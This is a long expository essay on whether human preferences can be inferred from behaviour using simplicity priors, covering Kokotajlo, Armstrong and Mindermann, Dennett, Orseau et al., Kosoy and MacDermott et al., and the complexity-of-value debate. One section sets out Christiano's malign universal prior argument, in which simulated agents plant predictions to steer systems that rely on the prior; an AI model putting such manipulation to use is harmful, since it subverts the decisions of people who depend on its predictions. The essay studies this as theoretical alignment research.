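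A reply posted under *Preferences and biases, the information argument* makes the related claim that "humans are always fully rational" explains all human behaviour and is strictly simpler than any explanation that includes biases. But this explanation doesn't predict any behaviour until someone specifies what people want. In the greedy pair, specifying that means writing out the whole policy, and if Kokotajlo is right, the policy's shortest description already includes the biases.

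The chain rule for Kolmogorov complexity reduces the dispute to one number. Let π be the policy, π* the shortest program for it, and B the facts about bias. In the form given by *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the rule is

K(π, B) = K(π) + K(B|π*) + O(1).

K(B|π*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs B given π* as input. O(1) is an error of at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the policy. A program can compute both π and B from the intended pair, so the pair's length is at least K(π, B), up to another constant. The degenerate pairs are about K(π) long, so the intended pair is longer than they are by at least K(B|π*), up to a constant. It may be longer still, since it also specifies what the person would do if they wanted something else.

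Kokotajlo's hypothesis requires K(B|π*) to be close to zero, while Armstrong expects it to be large. If the facts about bias add 100,000 bits, the hypothesis is almost certainly false, but if they add only ten, the rule may not settle the question because the unknown constants could be larger than ten bits.

K(B|π*) is conditioned on π*, the shortest program for the behaviour π, rather than on π itself. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* points out that the shortest program for an object provides more information than the object does. Running π* gives π, but no general method recovers π* from π. In the chess example, someone with the source code can see that the search stops after three moves, which someone with only a list of moves would have to work out.

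Finding π* from the policy takes few extra bits but an enormous amount of computing time. Given the policy and the length of π*, one could run every program of that length side by side until one produced the policy. If π* is a million bits long, stating its length takes 20 bits or a few more. So if Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true, a short procedure can get from behaviour to biases, but it requires running up to 2^1,000,000 programs. Economists and philosophers could never have tried this, so their failure to find a workable method is poor evidence that K(B|π*) is large.

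Armstrong and Mindermann's point about disagreement between judges is better evidence. If 1,000 well-informed people each divided the same policy differently, a short program could extract only a few of their answers from π*, and specifying a typical one would take about 10 bits. People disagree about what counts as a mistake in many kinds of situation, and if these disagreements vary independently, the bits needed for each are added together. This argument still holds against Kokotajlo's objection, although it suggests that there may be no single intended decomposition for his hypothesis to describe.

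### What ten bits are worth

Rohin Shah made a different objection, which is that a policy has a great many decompositions about as long as the intended one. If there are N of them and correctness is unrelated to length, the intended one has a 1/N chance of being the shortest, which is practically zero.

Kokotajlo replied that theories of similar length can still differ in length. One can always add a clause to a theory without changing its fit to the data, such as one that creates infinite energy in an interaction that never occurs. The new theory is longer, so a search by length finds the original first. Kokotajlo argued that if such variants defeated Occam's razor here, they would defeat it everywhere. Shah saw the merit of this argument for physics with unlimited data, but thought it plainly false that simplicity and correctness go together for planners and rewards.

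Suppose that Kokotajlo is right that the intended pair is the shortest, and that its only rival is 10 bits longer. An Occam-style prior then favours the intended pair by 2^10 to 1, or 1,024 to 1. Both pairs predict the same behaviour, so observing more of it can never change these odds, whereas in most sciences ten independent observations, each twice as probable on the rival theory, would cancel them. The odds would be just as fixed if the intended pair were the longer one.

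The number of rivals also matters, because their weights add up. If there are 5,000 rivals, each 10 bits longer than the intended pair, their combined weight is 5,000/1,024, or about 4.9, times that of the intended pair. The intended pair then has a probability of 1/(1 + 4.9), or about 17%.

| Number of rivals | Extra bits in each | Combined weight of the rivals, with the intended pair at 1 | Probability of the intended pair |
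|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.098 | 91% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 4.9 | 17% |
| 5,000 | 20 | 0.005 | 99.5% |
| 5,000,000 | 20 | 4.8 | 17% |

With 5,000 rivals at 10 bits, the intended pair is still the most probable single decomposition, since each rival has a probability of only 0.017%, so two-part MDL would select it. But a Bayesian assistant that weighed all the decompositions would assign a probability of 83% to one of the rivals being correct.

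That may do little harm, because many rivals might recommend the same help. If 4,000 of the 5,000 differed from the intended pair only in trivial ways, the assistant would assign about 83% probability to reward functions that lead to the right advice. A decomposition with the opposite reward function does much more harm than thousands that only add a pointless clause.

The total weight of the rivals is also limited. By the coding theorem, which *Information Distance in Multiples* (2009) credits to Leonid Levin, the total weight of all the programs that output an object equals the weight of the shortest one, up to a constant factor. Adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function turns any decomposition into a program for the policy. So if the intended pair is the shortest, all its rivals together can outweigh it only by some fixed factor, however complicated the person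 is. The theorem doesn't give the size of that factor. A constant of 3 bits would leave the intended pair with at least an eighth of the total weight, but a constant of 20 bits would guarantee it only about a millionth.

### Laws and initial conditions

Kokotajlo objects that the argument proves too much, using a parallel with physics. Let E be everything that ever happens, C the initial conditions of the universe, and L the laws that turn those conditions into everything else, so that L(C) = E. The laws correspond to the planner and the initial conditions to the reward function. One degenerate pair has empty initial conditions and the law "E happens". Another has E as the initial conditions and a law that leaves them unchanged. Either pair can contain the shortest description of E, so neither is much longer than the shortest pair.

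Philosophers of physics have built similar rivals to real theories. Chen (2022), in *The Simplicity of Physical Laws*, starts from classical electrodynamics, in which the world contains charged particles and an electromagnetic field. He removes the field from the contents of the world and adds an enormously complicated law that gives the field's value at every place and time. Another of his examples replaces Einstein's equation with a law that allows only the actual history of spacetime. Both new theories fit the evidence as well as the originals do. Chen uses simplicity to choose between them, and holds that the principle of preferring simpler laws is too basic to need further justification.

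Chen objects that these rivals have much more complicated laws. A penalty on the combined length of laws and conditions would hardly reflect this difference, because one can state the law for the actual history as "only what Einstein's equation produces from these initial conditions", which adds few bits. Kokotajlo is therefore right that the construction carries over to physics. But Chen excludes the rivals by looking at the laws separately, so the success of physics is not much evidence that combined length alone picks out the right division.

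Kokotajlo says that the division between laws and conditions makes a practical difference in physics when we ask counterfactual questions, such as whether anyone would have launched a nuclear missile if the launch codes had appeared on the internet. We usually answer such questions by changing the conditions, keeping the laws and working out what follows. If the conditions are empty and the law is "E happens", changing the conditions has no effect, so we would conclude that posting the codes would have been safe.

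Armstrong replied that the human policy already covers hypothetical situations. Physicists who had unlimited data and computing power, and could predict what would happen under any conditions, would have finished their task. An observer with the corresponding knowledge of a person would still have to separate wants from errors. A commenter added that a Solomonoff-style predictor can handle the launch codes without any division into laws and conditions. One adds a record of the codes appearing online to the data and asks what comes next. (Strictly, this forecasts what follows when the codes appear, which may differ from the effect of posting them.)

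Physicists can also test a division between laws and initial conditions by experiment, changing the conditions and keeping the law the same. According to *A perspective on the landscape problem* (2012), telling the two apart requires "many instances to apply the law to". For example, a ball dropped from one metre lands after about 0.45 seconds. The law "balls land after 0.45 seconds" fits that drop, but a drop from two metres takes 0.64 seconds and refutes it.

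This works for small parts of the universe. Smolin (2013), in *Temporal naturalism*, stresses that ordinary science studies such parts against a background it treats as fixed, and that the universe as a whole has no such background. It has only one set of initial conditions and one history. Kokotajlo's parallel is closest at this scale, where the ambiguity seems as real for physics as for preferences.

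Physicists can expose a false law about falling balls by varying the conditions, but an observer can't expose a false account of what a person wants in the same way. To test a proposed planner, the observer would have to give the same planner different reward functions and watch the resulting policies. The person, however, has one reward function, which the observer never sees, and one policy. Paying the person a dollar to eat salad changes their situation, and treating the payment as a known change in reward assumes that they want money. Studying many people provides more instances only if they all share a planner, which is another assumption.

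### Kokotajlo's own doubts

Kokotajlo has his own reasons for suspecting that Occam's razor is insufficient after all. One is that the shortest program for a person's behaviour may not divide into a planner and a reward function. He expects better theories of the mind to describe many components. People would then argue about which components a machine should be faithful to and which it should try to improve on, and their answers might depend on what they think rationality is.

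This problem arises even with the chess program. Its goal may be pieces, as supposed above, or it may be winning, with the piece values as a rule of thumb. Both accounts contain the same search and piece values and differ only in where they draw the dividing line, so their lengths could be almost equal. An assistant that accepted the first account might save the queen even when doing so loses the game. Shah would expect worse difficulties with people, because he would be astonished if a reward function in their heads drove their behaviour. If the shortest program simulates each cell of a brain, it may contain no obvious place to draw the line.

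Kokotajlo also describes a person who professes to care about the poor but gives little, gives it conspicuously and gives it to ineffective causes. One account is that the person cares, and a series of special excuses explains their pattern of giving. Another is that the person wants to be seen, by others and by themselves, as caring. Both accounts fit the behaviour, but the second is much shorter. If we conclude from this that the person doesn't really care, we are using something like Occam's razor to infer a preference, which isn't enough if we think the longer account could still be true. Kokotajlo doesn't see the case as a counterexample to his hypothesis, but it gives the hypothesis only limited support, because both accounts assume that people pursue their goals with some competence. Dropping that assumption can add many more accounts to the comparison.

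His strangest doubt concerns the universal prior, the set of starting weights in Solomonoff's predictor. According to *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that this prior may be "malign". A program can simulate a universe with simple laws, which take few bits, and read its output from some spot inside it. Intelligent life might evolve in such a universe and realise that people elsewhere use the universal prior to make decisions. These beings could then write accurate predictions at a spot that a short program would read, and later change them to serve their own ends.

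A more ordinary program for, say, a camera's data has to specify how the camera works and where in the universe it is. Christiano thought it plausible that the manipulators start with more than a millionth or a billionth of the prior's weight, a handicap of only 20 to 30 bits. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops the argument with further examples.

In Kokotajlo's version, the inhabitants of a simple universe simulate ours and write out his policy in giant flaming letters. The shortest program for his behaviour might then be "Run this universe until you find the letters, then read them out". In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the inhabitants couldn't use this to deceive the observer about Kokotajlo's actions, because the observer already knows his policy and would reject a program that got a single action wrong. But the shortest program would no longer be the intended decomposition,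 so the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis would be false.

One critic of Christiano's argument replies that the inhabitants cannot find out which part of their world the program reads, or how it converts that part into output. For every program that prints a 1 at some point, an equally short one prints a 0 instead. The inhabitants therefore could not direct a message to anyone, and any attempt to change the output would probably ruin the predictions that gave their universe its weight.

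Another doubt, discussed in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, is that the manipulators must understand the prior well enough to control it while using far less computing power than the prior takes to run. A respondent there answers that such gaps are common because methods of solving the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency. Cole Wyeth used to think that a predictor which reasons correctly about whether it is in a simulation is not under attack. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), he says he has moved some way towards Christiano's view.

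Kokotajlo suggests that a prior which also penalises running time might suit finite minds better. How much this helps depends on the penalty. Levin's logarithmic measure adds only about 332 bits for a simulation of 10^100 steps, far less than the thousands of bits a program could save by running it. A penalty equal to the running time itself would rule the simulation out. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the indifferent pair stays near the minimum under both measures, but the intended pair could again be slightly simpler. Kokotajlo says he doesn't know whether it would be.

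## The view that a goal should be much simpler than the behaviour it explains

Armstrong and Kokotajlo disagree about which decomposition is the shortest, but both measure the planner and the reward function together. Other researchers think it makes sense to say that a system wants something if describing the goal takes far fewer bits than describing what the system does. The greedy reward function, which rewards people for doing whatever they do, fails this test because it contains the whole policy.

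### Dennett's intentional stance

The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. From the physical stance, one traces the currents through its circuits. From the design stance, one reads its program and assumes it runs as designed. From the intentional stance, one works out which move would be best, given the computer's information about the game, and predicts that move. Dennett calls anything we can usefully predict from the intentional stance an intentional system, however it works inside.

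In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) connects this stance with description length. He considers a picture of 900 dots in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, apart from some random errors. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If nine dots are wrong, identifying each one takes about 10 bits, so the exceptions take about 90 bits and the rule a few more. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, even the most efficient list of exceptions takes about 730 bits. If half are wrong, the rule saves nothing. For Dennett, a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

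He thinks wants and beliefs are real patterns in this sense. Someone could build a chess computer in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to one simple rule. One could predict its next move by calculating the state of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. Looking for the best move on the board takes far less work, but it sometimes gives the wrong answer because the program may play badly.

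Critics object that this makes whether someone has wants depend on who is watching. *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* discusses a Martian scientist who can calculate the motion of every particle in a person's body, and so can predict what the person will do without attributing wants to them. Dennett replies that the Martian would still miss a real pattern. The observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is in much the same position, since it already knows the whole policy. Attributing wants can't improve its predictions but might still shorten its description of the policy.

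### Devices and agents

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg turned the choice of stance into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent by the goal it pursues. The observer starts with a probability of 1/2 for each class and spreads it over many particular devices and agents. After watching the system, the observer applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

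where M_g is the probability that the mixture of agents gives to the observed behaviour, and M_d is the probability that the mixture of devices gives to it. Each bit by which the agent mixture shortens the record, compared with the device mixture, doubles the odds that the system is an agent.

The experimenters tested this on a triangle that moves around a small maze containing four coloured balloons. A device picks its next move from its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. With four moves and six kinds of cell, there are 24 combinations. A fixed rule assigns one move to each combination, so there are about 3 × 10^14 possible rules. An agent heads for one of the balloons by a shortest route but sometimes makes wrong moves, at an unknown rate that the observer averages over. The experimenters chose the triangle's paths themselves. The table converts their results into bits.

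| Path of the triangle | Bits as a device | Bits as an agent | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 | About 4 in a billion |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 29.0 | 65.7 | Less than 1 in 10 million |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 | 99.9% |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 120.5 | 103.9 | 99.999% |
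| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 | 8% |

The triangle that wastes 30 steps on its way to the blue balloon still counts as an agent, because the balloon is so hard to reach that a simple reactive rule would probably fail. A plain list of the moves in the random path takes 200 bits, so neither mixture captures a pattern in it.

Another path starts towards one balloon and then turns back towards the green one. If agents must keep the same goal throughout, describing the path takes 132.9 bits if the triangle is an agent and 93.0 if it is a device, so the triangle is almost certainly a device. If agents may occasionally switch goals, the agent description takes only 43.7 bits, and the triangle is almost certainly an agent. The path and the four balloons are the same in both calculations, so the observer's conclusion reversed because the experimenters changed the assumptions about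 how agents behave.

They had also excluded the degenerate decompositions by hand, since none of their four goals rewards the triangle for its own moves. Orseau and colleagues describe a more general version in which the observer considers every computable device and every computable reward function, with a Solomonoff-style prior over each. But they point out that the invariance theorem then weakens the distinction between agents and devices. One of the devices is an interpreter for agents, a program that takes a goal and computes what an agent with that goal would do. If the interpreter takes 1,000 bits, any agent is also a device with a description at most 1,000 bits longer. The odds in favour of an agent can then never exceed 2^1,000 to 1, however long the observer watches. This limit is enormous, but it could be very low in a language with a built-in planner.

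They suggest using the speed prior, which also penalises computing time, so a device is penalised for any planning it does. This creates the opposite problem, because the agents in their mixture are not penalised for planning, so almost everything might look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest, for example, counting each bit of the goal twice. The factor of two may be sensible, but the theory doesn't require it.

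They also discuss a thermostat, a borderline case because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally short. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes the stricter condition that talk of wants is legitimate only if it unifies episodes that would otherwise seem unrelated. A thermostat would fail this condition because the mechanical rule already covers everything it does.

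### Goal-directed intelligence

AlphaGo's policy network is a clearer example than the thermostat. It can choose strong moves in the board game go without searching ahead. Describing it mechanically would take a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but its goal of winning at go is very simple to state. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, used this kind of gap in complexity to define what she calls goal-directed intelligence.

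Let U be a utility function, which scores whole histories in the way that a reward function scores single actions, and let ζ be a prior belief about how the world works. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if, for some U and ζ, every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ) + g.

Here C is complexity in bits, and D(ζ) measures how far the belief ζ departs from an Occam-style prior over possible worlds. A policy does at least as well as π if its expected utility under ζ is at least as high. So g is how many more bits the simplest such policy takes than the goal and belief together.

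Suppose a person's policy takes 10,000 bits to describe and the simplest possible policy takes 20. The intended goal and the person's beliefs together take 2,000 bits, and no policy below 9,000 bits serves that goal as well as the person does. Adding a wrapper to the policy takes 50 bits, and adding a minus sign takes 10. For the first three utility functions in the table, the belief can be the Occam-style prior, which adds no bits.

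| Utility function | Bits for goal and belief | Simplest policy that does at least as well | Largest g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for everything | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 1 for following the person's policy | 10,050 | 10,000 | −50 |
| −1 for following the person's policy | 10,060 | 20 | −10,040 |
| The intended goal | 2,000 | 9,000 | 7,000 |
| The intended goal, negated | 2,010 | 20 | −1,990 |

The reward for following the policy scores about zero because it is as complex as the policy. The negated goal is only 10 bits longer than the intended one, but it scores far lower because the person is good at achieving the intended goal and so bad at its opposite. A 20-bit policy such as "always take the first option" does better on the negated goal than the person does.

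Kosoy's definition can separate a goal from its negation because it only allows agents that pursue their goals competently. Armstrong and Mindermann also allow planners that pursue the opposite of the goal they are given. If we replaced "at least as well" with "at least as badly" in the definition, the negated goal would score 6,990 and the intended goal would fail. It is reasonable to assume that people are better at getting what they want than at avoiding it, but this assumption doesn't follow from a preference for simplicity.

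A general planning program, containing the goal, the belief and a search for the best action, could undermine the definition. It might need only 500 bits more than the 2,000 for the goal and belief, so the intended goal would score at most 500. Kosoy's first solution was to include computing time and memory in C, both for running the policy and for producing it. She takes the logarithm of the times, so that searching through all strings of n bits adds about as much to C as writing down n bits.

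Kosoy later realised that the definition also makes sense with description length alone. Solomonoff's prior is uncomputable, so no program can contain it and plan perfectly with it. If no computable policy can match an agent such as AIXI, that agent's goal-directed intelligence is infinite. Changing the reference language changes any score by at most a constant. She contrasts this with Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's earlier measure of intelligence, in which a badly chosen language can give a stupid policy the highest score.

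### Objections and a conjecture

One commenter on Kosoy's proposal objected that a short wrapper turns any policy into a reward function, so no policy could be much more complex than its goal. Kosoy agreed that this holds for the reward function made by the wrapper, but pointed out that another reward function may be far simpler than the policy. The commenter considered the wrapper's 50 or so extra bits a small addition, but for Kosoy even a goal that takes as many bits as the policy is too complex, because she wants it to take thousands fewer.

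Another commenter argued that two different utility functions can have the same best policy, so even a perfect maximiser's behaviour may not reveal which one it has. Kosoy answered that a helper doesn't need to identify the utility function, only to choose actions that score well under it. For example, a helper with more computing power might see that someone plays a game as well as their limited computing power allows, and then play better towards the same goal. But this works only if the helper's best play is similar under all the goals that explain the observed play equally well.

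Armstrong claimed that behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences, but Kosoy conjectured that it can if the agent is intelligent enough. Roughly, if a policy has very high goal-directed intelligence for one pair of goal and belief, and equally high intelligence for another pair, then the best policy for the second pair is also nearly the best for the first. In the same discussion, however, she said she thought her formal statement was false, though another version might work.

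Her later survey, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), develops the idea into the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM. A policy's score can be thought of as the number of bits in its description that contribute to its agency. She again rejects the utility function that merely rewards following the policy, and proposes a narrower conjecture that if AIXI follows the same policy for two computable utility functions, the two are equivalent in a certain local sense. According to a later edit, this conjecture is also false as stated, but other versions might be true.

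*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also identifies a problem for anyone who wants to help the agent. Presumably, an observer can infer the utility function almost perfectly only as the agent's intelligence goes to infinity, but such an agent already acts optimally and leaves the helper nothing to improve. With a less capable agent, mistakes about the goal might cancel out the helper's greater skill. Kosoy suggests giving the helper an additional advantage, such as better computing hardware, but has no theorem showing that it would outweigh the mistakes.

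### Measuring how well a goal predicts

A goal can also be judged by how well it predicts behaviour, without counting the bits needed to state it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a system's actions with those of imaginary agents that pursue a given utility function with varying competence. For a single decision, such an agent chooses action a with probability proportional to

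exp(β × expected utility of a).

If β is zero, the agent acts at random. A large positive β makes it almost always choose the best action, and a large negative β makes it almost always choose the worst. The measure uses the β that predicts the system best, and its value is how much better those predictions are than random guessing.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on the left or the right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 80%. Its average natural log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

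A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19 for the goal of getting it, since β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues prove more generally that negating a utility function never changes the score. They say one could give policies that do worse than random a negative score, but leave this out for simplicity. So their score measures how strongly the mouse's behaviour is related to the cheese, not whether the mouse wants it.

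A measure of goal-directedness has to exclude goals such as "make exactly these moves", which would give every deterministic policy the highest possible score. "Measuring Goal-Directedness" does this by choosing target variables, such as where a mouse ends up, that leave out the system's own actions. It mentions a penalty on complex utility functions as an alternative. Choosing target variables means that someone has to decide beforehand what the goal may be about, and a system that pursues something nobody thought to measure may score misleadingly low.

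One of their experiments shows a problem for preference inference. On a 4 by 10 grid, an agent has to reach a goal region without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it off course. They enlarged the region from one square to four and computed the best policy each time. As the task became easier, the policy's score for the true reward fell, because more policies do well at an easy task. But the highest score they found across many possible utility functions stayed high. The policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewards only those squares predicts its behaviour better than the true reward does. Similarly, someone who likes four desserts equally but always takes the nearest would seem to want only that one.

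### How a biased person fares

People are less competent than AIXI, and some of their mistakes are systematic. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, argues that an intentional stance based on ideal rationality leaves no coherent way to describe such mistakes. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives back two cents too little, we assume that he is bad at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat. Another of Stich's characters knows that one taste of chocolate will give him a week of painful hives, but he wants a chocolate bar and eats it. An ideally rational system has only the desires it ought to have, so if we treated him as one, we could not say that he wants the chocolate.

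Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, check whether a system's physical workings are consistent with it having beliefs and acting optimally on them. They don't claim that every agent is rational, but a person who regularly acts against their own goal would fail this test for that goal. The measures that allow for imperfect agents handle random errors better. For example, the triangle that took 66 steps still counted as an agent, and the mouse that went the wrong way 20% of the time still received a positive score.

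They do much worse with the person who orders salad and then eats cake. If the intended goal gives a reward of 1 for each choice of salad, the person gets 1 a day, while the very simple policy "always choose salad" gets 2. The intended goal therefore gets no credit under Kosoy's definition. A goal of always choosing cake fails for the same reason. A goal that rewards the person's actual choices is about as complex as the rule it explains.

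If the target is the dish eaten at dinner, MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives the goal of eating cake 0.69 for the evening choice and 0 for the morning order, because the evening choice alone determines the dish. The goal of eating salad also gets 0.69, with a negative β. An observer can therefore read the same score as success at getting cake or as consistent failure to get salad.

This example is too small for any goal to be much simpler than the behaviour, so a larger one is a better test of Kosoy's definition. Suppose again that a person's policy takes 10,000 bits and that the intended goal and the person's beliefs together take 2,000. The person makes so many mistakes that the simplest policy that serves the intended goal equally well takes only 2,500 bits, so the intended goal scores 500 (2,500 minus 2,000). A rival goal also counts the person's late-night snacking and procrastination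 as things they want. Together with the same beliefs, it takes 3,000 bits. The person does much better when judged by the rival goal, and the simplest policy that does as well takes 6,000 bits, so the rival scores 3,000.

The complexity penalty stops an observer from treating every mistake as something the person wants, since a goal that included every mistake would be as complex as the policy. But a regular mistake may take few bits to describe, and adding it to the goal can make the person look much more competent. Kosoy's definition would then favour a goal that includes the mistake, even though regular mistakes are often the ones people most want help with.

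An observer could try to fix this by allowing for temptation, much as Orseau and colleagues allowed for agents that switch goals. But if the salad eater may switch goals, neither choice is a mistake. To get the intended account, the observer's designer has to assume that the goal stays the same in the evening and the person fails to pursue it.

Kosoy thinks the objection that people have no utility function is confused. She compares a person's values to the sun's centre of mass, which is useful in astronomy even though it isn't perfectly well defined either. She would start by treating a person as a single agent and add complications such as inconsistency over time only if the simple model proves inadequate. This seems a sensible way to begin, but inconsistency over time is what makes the salad and cake case hard.

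Dennett himself doubts that economy of description always picks out one account. He imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who use different accounts of a woman named Ella's beliefs and desires. Both accounts are compact and predict her well over the long run, but their predictions sometimes differ, even about whether she will kill herself. Each man attributes his failed predictions to noise, and Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact that makes one account correct. In a footnote, he mentions a closer parallel to preference inference. Two people agree exactly about everything a machine will do, but interpret it as running different programs and so disagree about which of its actions are errors. Dennett says the question of which program it is really running has no answer.

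## How complex human values are, and relative to what

The worked example for Kosoy's definition used a combined length of 2,000 bits for a person's goal and beliefs, but only to make the arithmetic easy. Nobody has measured the description length of a real person's values. One estimate puts everything an adult likes or wants at millions or billions of lines of code. Another argument limits whatever is inborn to the 6 billion bits of the human genome. Since 2023, researchers have also debated whether a one-line question to a language model might be enough to specify human values. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different assumptions about what the observer already has.

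### Four lengths for one reward function

In a conditional complexity K(x|y), the program gets y as input, which can make it much shorter. A page of a novel may take several thousand bits, even after compression. Someone who already has the novel needs only the page number and a short instruction to copy that page, and a page number below 256 takes 8 bits.

Let R be the reward function in the intended decomposition. Its length can mean at least four things.

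| Length | What the observer already has | Claim that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| K(R) | Only the reference language | Nobody will write down human values by hand or hit on them by chance |
| K(R\|π) | The person's complete policy π | Simplicity will not find the intended decomposition, even with unlimited behavioural data (Conjecture 9) |
| K(R\|D) | Wide data D about human life, such as books, surveys and recordings | A machine could learn human values from data |
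| K(R\|M) | A trained model M | A designer could specify human values by referring to something the model has learned |

Anyone can describe y first and then use it to describe R. So, up to a constant,

K(R) ≤ K(y) + K(R|y).

If R takes 10 million bits to describe and y takes 1 million, K(R|y) must be at least about 9 million. But if y takes a billion bits, K(R|y) could be anything from almost nothing to 10 million. A large collection of human writing D or a large trained model M is very long, so even a very high K(R) puts no useful lower limit on K(R|D) or K(R|M).

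A program of modest length can train the model M on the data D, so anyone with D can run it and then pick out R inside M. K(R|D) is therefore at most K(R|M) plus the length of the training program, up to a constant. The same bound need not hold with D and M swapped, since the model may have failed to learn something that the data imply.

A short conditional description can still be hard to find. If 50 bits are enough to pick out R inside a model, there are about 10^15 strings of that length. Most of them pick out something else or nothing, so finding R requires knowing which string is right.

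### The case for a long description

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the best-known advocate of the view that K(R) is large. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), he argued that building a machine with good goals is possible but not simple. The *Complexity of value* entry on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this debate took place, defines the thesis as the claim that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, so a few simple rules can't summarize them.

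The philosopher William Frankena listed things that people value for their own sake, including life, health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and novelty. According to Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia about AI alignment, nobody could encode this list in one page of Python code. A page of 50 lines with 60 characters each holds 24,000 bits. The list is long, and most items need their own definition to separate valuable forms from worthless ones. For example, a program that counted friendships would have to exclude paid flatterers.

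Yudkowsky had earlier made the point with a story about a genie, which *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) discusses at length. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be farther from its centre, and the genie throws her out of the building. The wish should have required that she survive. But she could survive with horrible burns, so the wish needs another condition, and each added condition makes the description longer.

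A related essay, also called *Complexity of value*, contrasts values with the search for truth. It suggests that a learner might in principle investigate any factual subject by preferring hypotheses that are simpler and that match the evidence. Values, the essay argues, have many independent parts and no such core, so a machine that has learned to act well on three kinds of problem may act badly on a fourth. Two-part MDL combines roughly these two preferences. If the essay is right, MDL could therefore be close to a complete method for finding facts, but no equally short method would tell a machine what is good.

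### Complexity and fragility

LessWrong distinguishes the complexity of human values from their fragility, the thesis that losing even a small part of them could lead to results most people would find unacceptable. It compares this to dialing a friend's phone number with nine of the ten digits correct, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend.

Fragility needs separate evidence from complexity, because something can be fragile without being complex, or the reverse. A ten-digit phone number takes only about 33 bits, yet one wrong digit is enough to make it fail. A photograph may take millions of bits and still look much the same after losing a few thousand pixels.

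Yudkowsky's evidence comes from thought experiments. He writes in *In Praise of Boredom* that losing any one of sympathy, boredom or consciousness would remove most of the future's expected value. A machine that kept every human value except the taste for novelty might search for the best possible experience and then repeat it forever.

The example is persuasive for a machine with enormous power that nobody can correct. An assistant that ignored novelty when ordering dinner would keep choosing the same good meal until someone complained. So how much a missing component matters depends on what the machine can do as well as on the values.

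*Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* accepts that human values are complex but argues that they could lead to a simple future. Someone with intricate tastes in food may still order the same dish every night. Simple behaviour therefore isn't good evidence of simple preferences.

The thesis also depends on what one takes values to be. Arbital acknowledges that nobody can establish it definitely without first settling on a theory of what makes things valuable. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure is good for its own sake, may expect R to be fairly short, but still has to define pleasure. People might also come to endorse simpler values after long reflection than they hold now.

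Armstrong and Mindermann agree with Yudkowsky that human values are complex, and cite Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, who argued the same in 2012. They also say that a reward function is usually much more succinct than the policy it explains. These claims are compatible because a reward function of 10 million bits would be far too long to write on a page, but only 1% of the length of a billion-bit policy.

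### What a long description rules out

An older version of LessWrong's *Complexity of value* infers that a random artificial agent is highly unlikely to maximise human values. If R takes 1,000 bits, an Occam-style prior gives it a weight of about 2^(−1,000), or 1 in 10^301. But other goals may also be good enough, and the chance of drawing an acceptable goal is the combined weight of all acceptable goals. The inference therefore also relies on human values being fragile. If most small changes to R are harmless, that chance is much higher than the length of R suggests, though it could still be tiny.

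A long description also makes it hopeless to write R by hand, but that doesn't mean a machine can't learn R. In its 2017 research agenda, as quoted by Barnett, MIRI itself compares the problem to recognising cats. Writing a rule that identifies cats in pictures is implausibly difficult, but people can write a program that learns to identify them from examples. Barnett concludes that the complexity thesis rules out only extremely naive approaches, in which programmers write the whole utility function themselves.

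Arbital made a similar point in terms of description length. A function that outputs our true values from all the available evidence seems likely to be much shorter than a description of those values, just as a program that learns about cats is shorter than a complete description of how cats look. Arbital added that, as of 2017, every formal proposal for such a function had quickly failed.

Under the Occam bound, a learner needs more labels to guarantee a given accuracy when R takes more bits to describe. Suppose people label situations as good or bad and always label them correctly. If K(R) is a million bits, a learner that picks the shortest hypothesis consistent with the labels needs about 69 million of them to guarantee an error below 1%. If the learner already has data D, and K(R|D) is only 10,000 bits, it needs about 690,000.

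Preference inference lacks correct labels, because a record of choices doesn't show which ones were mistakes. The cat parallel works because people agree on which pictures show cats and can label them reliably.

### What a genome can hold

The human genome has about 3 billion positions, each with one of four chemical letters, which takes 2 bits to specify. The genome therefore holds at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Only some of this concerns the brain, and only some of that concerns what people want.

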